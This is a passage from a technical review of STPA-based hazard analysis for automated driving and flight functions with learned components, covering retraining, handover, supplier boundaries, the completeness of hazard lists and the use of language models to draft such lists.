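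UniSTPA extends the analysis to five stages, from choosing scenarios to driving on the road. Kou and colleagues apply it to a Level 3 motorway driving function. They define four losses, including the loss of users' trust, and six hazards. Two of the hazards, operating outside the design domain and failing to transfer control safely, concern the start or end of the active period. They publish 14 examples of unsafe control actions, 11 of which occur before deployment.

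| Stage | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The scenarios leave out cars weaving between lanes where ramps join and leave the motorway |
| Data preparation | 3 | The map lacks temporary speed limits at roadworks |
| Training | 4 | The training goal favours fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The validator misses conflicts between paths in dense, fast traffic |
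| Deployment | 3 | The system does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its domain |

The roadworks example resembles a detail of the fatal Ford crash in Philadelphia, where the car's map still had the old speed limit. The analysis gives four possible causes for the missing takeover request: an insensitive domain monitor, slow communication, a badly chosen threshold, and a prompt that drivers do not notice at high speed.

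Kou and colleagues claim that traditional STPA would have missed most of these unsafe control actions, but they did not carry out a traditional analysis for comparison. The claim is doubtful, because an analyst who asked why the car fails to brake for debris could well find "too few images of debris in the training data" in the fourth step of traditional STPA. With UniSTPA, the analyst would record the same problem as an unsafe action by the development team. This has the practical advantage of showing who is responsible for the problem, which a list of causes may not do.

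Many of the resulting requirements are too vague to test. One is to optimise the network's architecture for small moving objects, but it gives no size, distance or detection rate, so nobody can show that it has been met. A tester could check a requirement such as "detect a 15-centimetre object at 100 metres in 99 of 100 cases".

The team also designed monitors for the car's motion, its perception and its planned path. Depending on the risk, the system can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, escalate to another function or deactivate itself. None of the 14 published examples examines deactivation as a command that could itself be unsafe.

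### What must be redone after retraining?

The RL-STPA loop ends with a retrained policy, which is a new component. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) points out that retraining invalidates a previously determined hazard boundary, which separates safe conditions from those that lead to a hazard. Engineers would then have to repeat the whole verification.

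The paper proposes looking for combinations of conditions and component behaviour that lead to a hazard, without reference to any particular network. For example, a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead, it must start braking within about 0.45 seconds. That limit depends on the car's speed and brakes, so it applies to every version of the network. After retraining, engineers only have to remeasure how often the network takes longer than that.

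The same distinction applies to the rest of the analysis:

| Part of the analysis | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Losses, hazards and constraints | Still valid, unless the task or the design domain has changed |
| Control diagram | Still valid if the network has the same inputs, outputs and authority |
| Unsafe control actions | Still valid, because they describe commands and contexts |
| Loss scenarios that explain the network's errors | Redo |
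| Operating limits from tests, such as a maximum wind speed | Measure again |
| Activation conditions based on the training data | Redo |
| Activation conditions based on physics, such as the distance to a geofence | Still valid |
| Monitors that use the network's own uncertainty | Recalibrate |

The parts that make no claim about the network survive, which is the main attraction of the any-output assumption.

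Measuring again can take a lot of testing. If an old policy succeeds in 95% of flights and a new one in 99%, a team needs roughly 300 flights with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 20 flights each, an improvement from 19 successes to 20 is almost no evidence that the new policy is better, and a new weakness of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

Research on self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour during operation, helps to sort the cases. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which changes it. Earlier analyses looked for hazards only in the managed part. This paper treats the managing part as a controller too, so the analysis also covers unsafe commands to change the configuration.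 It distinguishes four types of change. The illustrative examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Type | Definition | Example for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety-critical functions | A new network for the car's voice assistant |
| I | The system chooses among options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | A switch between two steering networks, both approved for the whole design domain |
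| II | The options are safe only in certain conditions, which the system checks first | A steering network that the car uses only after dark |
| III | Nobody has shown the options to be safe beforehand, so the system has to assess them during operation | A car that retrains its steering network on yesterday's drive |

A carmaker that retrains a network in its own laboratory is not running a self-adaptive system in this sense, but the types still show that laboratory testing keeps changes out of Type III. A car that retrained itself overnight would need to repeat the activation analysis, the tests and the safety argument without human involvement.

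Type II changes create a handover while the function is active. If the car enters a tunnel by day and loads its night network, a second controller takes over a moving vehicle and has to start from a state it can handle. The car also has to estimate whether it is dark enough to switch, which brings all the difficulties of an estimated activation condition.

Updates from the carmaker need the same care. Installing a new network is unsafe if the function is active, if the car's sensors differ from those on the test cars, or if the monitor still uses the old version's thresholds. Molloy and McDermid warn that a car's behaviour may change overnight after an update, making its mistakes harder for the driver to predict.

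### York's overall approach

The York group has combined its methods into a framework for the whole vehicle, which McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe. It is based on a cycle in which the system senses, understands, decides and acts, and it has five processes:

| Process | Subject |
|---|---|
| SACE | The safety of the whole system in its surroundings |
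| SAUS | Errors in the system's model of the world, using the guideword method |
| SADA | Decisions that would be unsafe even with a perfect model |
| AMLAS | The data, training, testing and deployment of each learned component |
| SOCA | Whether the system is ethically and socially acceptable |

SACE sets the safety requirements for the vehicle. SAUS and SADA translate them into requirements for perception and decisions, and AMLAS collects evidence that the learned components meet them. The framework links a training decision to a hazard on the road. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA attempt to make the same link in a single diagram.

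*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes a method for analysing decisions without access to the network's rules. The method lists the system's decision points, the options at each point, the real situation and the system's estimate of it. For example, if a driverless shuttle is at a roundabout with a cyclist approaching, entering is dangerous whether the shuttle fails to detect the cyclist or detects the cyclist but misjudges the gap. Better perception would prevent only the first error. Stopping when there is no cyclist may also be dangerous, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

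The number of combinations grows quickly. Each fact can be true or false in reality and true or false in the system's belief, so four options and two facts give 64 cases (4 × 4²). With five facts there are 4,096. Osborne and colleagues limit the work by including only facts relevant to the decision, so the result depends on which facts the analyst judges relevant.

The York framework addresses the limits of the operating domain more directly than the other adaptations do. SACE requires a plan for entering and leaving the domain safely, and one of its eight phases covers operation outside the domain when handing control to a person would be impractical or unethical. McDermid and colleagues also suggest that systems in which a person and the automation share control may be riskier than fully automated ones, because supervision and handover are difficult.

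AMLAS has had more use than SACE. The York group and a satellite company applied it to a network that detects wildfires from orbit, and an independent team used it for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, using a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, staying too long in unsafe zones or hitting obstacles. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not specify how much evidence is enough. They also list keeping a system safe throughout its life, including during retraining, as an open problem.

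### Can the scope hold if the causes lie in training?

An analysis from activation to deactivation seems to conflict with all of these adaptations, which spend most of their effort on events months before anyone switches the function on. Consider a car that follows an old lane marking out of its lane at roadworks. A plausible history, with invented dates, might be:

| Time before the hazard | Event | Who could have changed it |
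|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The training images include no removed lane markings | The data team |
| 8 months | The training goal gives no extra weight to narrow lanes | The training team |
| 3 months | The test scenarios leave out roadworks | The test team |
| 1 week | The map does not show the temporary lanes | The map supplier |
| 10 minutes | The driver activates the function with roadworks ahead | The driver and the activation check |
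| 1 second | The car starts to follow the old marking | The function, its monitor and the driver |

The hazard, a car leaving its lane under the function's control, can arise only while the function is active or shortly afterwards. The scope can therefore still limit which hazards the analysis covers, but not which causes, because four of the six events happened before activation and developers and suppliers could have prevented those four most cheaply.

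A search for causes never ends unless there is a limit on how far back it goes. The training images may lack roadworks because the budget was too small, and the budget may have been small because a competitor was about to launch. Leveson and Thomas's rule for system boundaries offers a reasonable limit. The team traces each cause back as far as the decisions it can influence, and records anything earlier as an assumption with a named owner. For Have Leash, the control diagram would then have included the people who chose the simulator and wrote the reward, while the list of six hazards could have stayed the same.

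## How complete are the hazard lists that these methods produce?

A team that traces causes only as far as the decisions it can influence knows where its list of causes ends, but it has no similar way to tell which hazards it never thought of.

"Complete" could refer to the hazards, to their causes, or to the changes between the states of the function. Nobody can prove that a list contains every hazard, because the list depends on which losses the team considered and how well they imagined the function's surroundings. The engineers who designed the anti-theft device in the Washington rental cars could have followed every step of STPA correctly and still not thought of ferries. A list of causes cannot be complete, because each cause has causes of its own.

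Changes of state are easier to cover. A function with five states (off, available, active, handing back and fallback) has 5 × 4 = 20 possible changes, and a team can examine all of them. The result is complete for those five states, but the team may have left out a state. On the XQ-58A, for example, "autonomy mode" could be on before the agent was in control. Adding that state to the five raises the number of changes to 30, and an analyst who listed only five would have no reason to examine the other ten.

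### Comparing methods on the same system

Nobody knows the true number of hazards, so researchers usually test a method by comparing it with others. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) considered four methods for automatic emergency braking: STPA, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in several functions can combine into something dangerous. They judged the methods with a technology acceptance model, which researchers use to explain why people adopt a tool. Such a model can show which method engineers are willing to use, but not which one misses the fewest hazards.

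In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) measured the output more directly by having 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. The students analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA covered a larger number of different software safety requirements, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. Some of its advantage may come from the extra hours, as in Montes's comparison of flight test plans.

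*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that helps a car avoid collisions ahead. FMEA found more hazards from component failures and STPA found more from software errors, according to the literature review in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The same review cites several other comparisons in which STPA found everything that the older methods found, and more.

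These results may conflict less than they seem to. An STPA scenario such as "the brake computer receives no wheel-speed signal" covers a dead sensor, a cut wire and a loose connector, which FMEA might list as three failures. Someone who counts rows would then rank FMEA higher, even though both methods cover the same failures. The FMEA rows are still more useful to an engineer who has to choose a connector.

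Some developers use several methods instead of choosing one. Waymo uses STPA for complex systems, along with fault trees and FMEA, and it developed its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). An automated bus project runs HAZOP and STPA in sequence (*Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*).

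These comparisons are weak evidence about activation and handover because none of the systems in them takes over from a person for a while and then hands control back. Emergency braking and anti-lock brakes start themselves and act for a few seconds. NHTSA's lane-centering study is more relevant, and its HAZOP and STPA results differed on whether a failed activation is hazardous.

### What the counts measure

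In 2025 Elizebeth, Khastgir and Jennings published an STPA of an automated lane keeping system, the Level 3 function that UN Regulation 157 covers. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 87 potential unsafe control actions from this analysis. The causes included software faults, sensor limitations and drivers' overreliance on the system. Overreliance matters most at a handover, so the analysis probably covered at least part of that step, but the total is not enough to tell how many of the 87 concern activation or handover.

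By contrast, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues found 27 for a fully automated vehicle in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017).

| System | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Fully automated vehicle | 27 |
| Remotely piloted model of an airliner | 73 |
| Automated lane keeping system | 87 |
| Air taxi operations | 317 |
| Have Raider wingman | 392 |

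The length of a hazard list depends heavily on its level of detail, so a longer list is not necessarily more complete. A fully automated vehicle has to do everything a lane keeping system does and more, yet its list is less than a third as long. An analyst who splits "steer" into "steer left" and "steer right" roughly doubles the entries for that command without finding anything new. The air taxi team also used seven forms of unsafe command instead of the handbook's four, for example by separating "too early" from "too late".

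### The flight testers' account

The model airliner is a 1:8.5 scale Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. McCafferty and Bumgardner began with five hazards: loss of control, fire, structural failure, limited performance, and flying or taxiing too close to something. As they worked, they added failure to collect data, and exposure of people to electrical power, radio waves or moving propellers. Their list of losses had included injury from the start, but partway through they found that they had not fully covered the dangers to ground crew, so they widened the scope to include ground and laboratory tests.

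The team also had to correct its understanding of the aircraft. It drew a "datalink management unit" as a controller before the design engineers explained that it was an Ethernet switch. Team members also insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps. The programmer then confirmed that the code contained such a command but that it was disabled. Mistakes like these can add false hazards or hide real ones, and even a careful search of the incorrect diagram would not reveal them.

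Switching between the pilot and the flight computer was in scope, and it produced some of the most specific entries:

- An operator who changes seats during a flight might knock the autopilot switch when nobody is ready to fly.
- Someone might move the throttle lever while the computer is flying. The lever's position would no longer match the engines when the operator switched the autopilot off, and no display showed its position.
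- An indicator showed that the computer was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had done so.

The remedies were mostly procedures, because the design was already final. The team banned seat changes in flight and told operators to switch the computer on expecting it *not* to take control.

The team reconsidered or removed any unsafe control action for which it could not find a cause, and this rule probably made the list less complete. It keeps the tables short, but a team's failure to think of a cause is weak evidence that no cause exists. The rule would be a bad one for a learned component, whose errors engineers often cannot explain.

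McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis took much longer than a conventional one. They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures, partly because they had chosen to leave out component failures, which an earlier analysis had covered. They could not determine from STPA whether the batteries suited the motors, although considering the hazard of limited performance led them to discuss battery margins. They expect STPA to find more risks than the conventional method, but they base this on judgement rather than on counts from two parallel analyses.

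### Suppliers who cannot see the whole car

STPA assumes that the analyst can draw the whole control structure, but in the car industry often nobody outside the carmaker can. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 safety experts from Swedish industry with an average of 12 years' experience in safety. Nouri and Törner work at Volvo Cars.

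| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency | 12 of 14 |
| The supplier of a subsystem does not get the definition of the whole function | 12 of 14 |
| The supplier sees only the information relevant to its own part | 11 of 14 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of scenarios, so their hazard lists are incomplete | 8 of 14 |

This division is a bigger problem for handovers than for most functions. One company may supply the steering network, another the camera that watches the driver, and a third the display. None of them is responsible for the hazard that the network stops steering while the driver is looking at the display.

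Nouri and colleagues propose a version called Sub-STPA, in which the supplier starts from the safety requirements that the carmaker has derived, instead of listing losses and hazards, and draws only its own part. In their camera system example, the diagram shrinks from eight elements to two, so they estimate that analysing the whole system would take about four times the effort. Eleven of the 14 experts preferred Sub-STPA for such a supplier. The result is more credible because the interviewers concealed which method was their own, but the experts were choosing between two presentations and had not tried Sub-STPA on a real project.

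Sub-STPA makes it easier to trace a supplier's requirement back to a hazard, but it doesn't make the hazard list more complete and could make gaps harder to find. If the carmaker has overlooked a hazard, the supplier receives no requirement for it and has no step for asking what is missing. A supplier that knows its camera loses lane markings on wet concrete needs a way to report this to the carmaker.

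### Lists that nobody finishes

A list can also be too long to use. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system, including duplicates and items nobody can act on.

In the air taxi study, Elizebeth and colleagues looked for causes of only 110 of their 317 unsafe control actions. From those 110, they identified 377 causes and 432 requirements, which they reduced to 124 distinct high-priority requirements. The list includes the other 207 unsafe control actions, but not their causes or the safeguards that a search for causes would have suggested.

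The choice of the 110 therefore matters a great deal. The team ranked the commands by the severity of the loss, the controller's place in the diagram, and expert scores that included likelihood of occurrence. STPA normally leaves likelihood out, and McCafferty and Bumgardner found that this stopped people from dismissing an error because "the operator would never do that". Including likelihood could lower the rank of a rare handover, as a low exposure grade does in a HARA.

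Chen and colleagues try to make the ranking of requirements less subjective with a simulation that varies each expert score by up to 10%, perhaps 1,000 times, and averages the resulting ranks. The simulation shows whether small changes in the scores would alter the order, but it can't correct an error that the experts share. If they all underrate a hazard, the simulation will consistently rank it low.

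### Would two teams find the same hazards?

The direct test of repeatability is to have two teams apply the same method to the same system and compare their lists. The comparisons above are between different methods, so they do not settle whether any one method is repeatable. Other evidence suggests that analysts' judgement matters a lot. For example, the single team that assigned all the grades in the protection vehicle's HARA graded similar events differently.

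The overlap between two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 are missing.

This estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 easy hazards, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Each team then finds about 50, with an overlap of about 38. The formula gives a total of about 65, and the teams have found about 62 between them. They would conclude that they had missed three or four hazards, when they had missed about 38. A large overlap shows that the method is repeatable, but the list may still be incomplete.

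Analysts can also check a hazard list for gaps against the rest of the analysis. Nouri and colleagues point out that every unsafe control action should lead to at least one listed hazard, and that if one doesn't, the list is incomplete. McCafferty and Bumgardner made the same check between hazards and losses. Both checks take little effort, but they reveal a missing hazard only if the analysis already includes something related to it, such as an unsafe control action or a loss.

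Watching people use the function is a more independent check. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams, while a hidden person drove. The assessors thought aloud as the car asked them to take over. One theme in their comments was the need to understand why the car had made a request. An analyst who had listed only requests that come too late or not at all could easily miss one that comes in time but leaves the driver searching for the reason. The assessors mostly stayed attentive, so the study is less informative about drivers who stop watching the road.

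### Language models as helpers

A language model can produce a long list quickly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o in an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. The analysis produced a list of 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of people the app might affect. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with a person supervising.

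Hong and colleagues say that without this analysis they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Some entries, however, are not hazards in the STPA handbook's sense. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard and assumes a solution without stating the problem. The team designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards and did not compare the results with an expert's.

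Using the model saves less time than it appears to, because someone has to read the output. At one minute per hazard, reading 1,159 hazards takes more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compares ChatGPT's output with published STPA results from human experts for emergency braking and one other system. Such a comparison needs a good human analysis, but the one for emergency braking left out the last two steps of STPA, including the search for causes. Even with a complete human analysis, an extra item from ChatGPT could be a mistake or a hazard the experts missed, so someone has to judge each one.

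Both studies used models that newer ones have far surpassed, so the quality of their entries is a poor guide to what a team would get today. Even with a better model, it would still be hard to know which hazards are missing. A team could run the same model ten times and compare the lists, but every run relies on the same training data, so a hazard that is hard to find in one run is probably hard to find in all of them. Using a model to keep records is safer. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that also helps to manage and trace the parts of an analysis, which matters when a design change affects entries in several tables.

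### Do better lists prevent accidents?

The studies in this section measure hazard list entries, hours and opinions, but none measures accidents avoided.

Measuring whether a better hazard analysis reduces accidents would take a lot of flying or driving. Suppose test programmes have one accident per 1,000 flights and a better analysis halves that rate. Researchers would need about 46,000 flights with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The programmes would also have to be alike in every other way, which is unlikely because teams tend to choose STPA for their most complex systems.

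Changes to designs and rules are easier to observe. Of the 124 high-priority requirements for air taxis, 56 had no counterpart in existing regulations, policies or procedures, and the findings contributed to a publication by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The XQ-58A sessions also revealed problems that the ordinary safety reviews had not resolved. These results show that an analysis can reveal problems worth fixing, but not how many accidents the fixes will prevent.

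A manufacturer could learn more by freezing its hazard list before a function enters service and checking every later incident against it. If all of the first 30 incidents matched an entry, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such incidents come from unlisted hazards. Someone outside the team should decide what counts as a match. The match should include the cause and the state of the function, because an entry as broad as "the car leaves its lane" would otherwise match almost anything.
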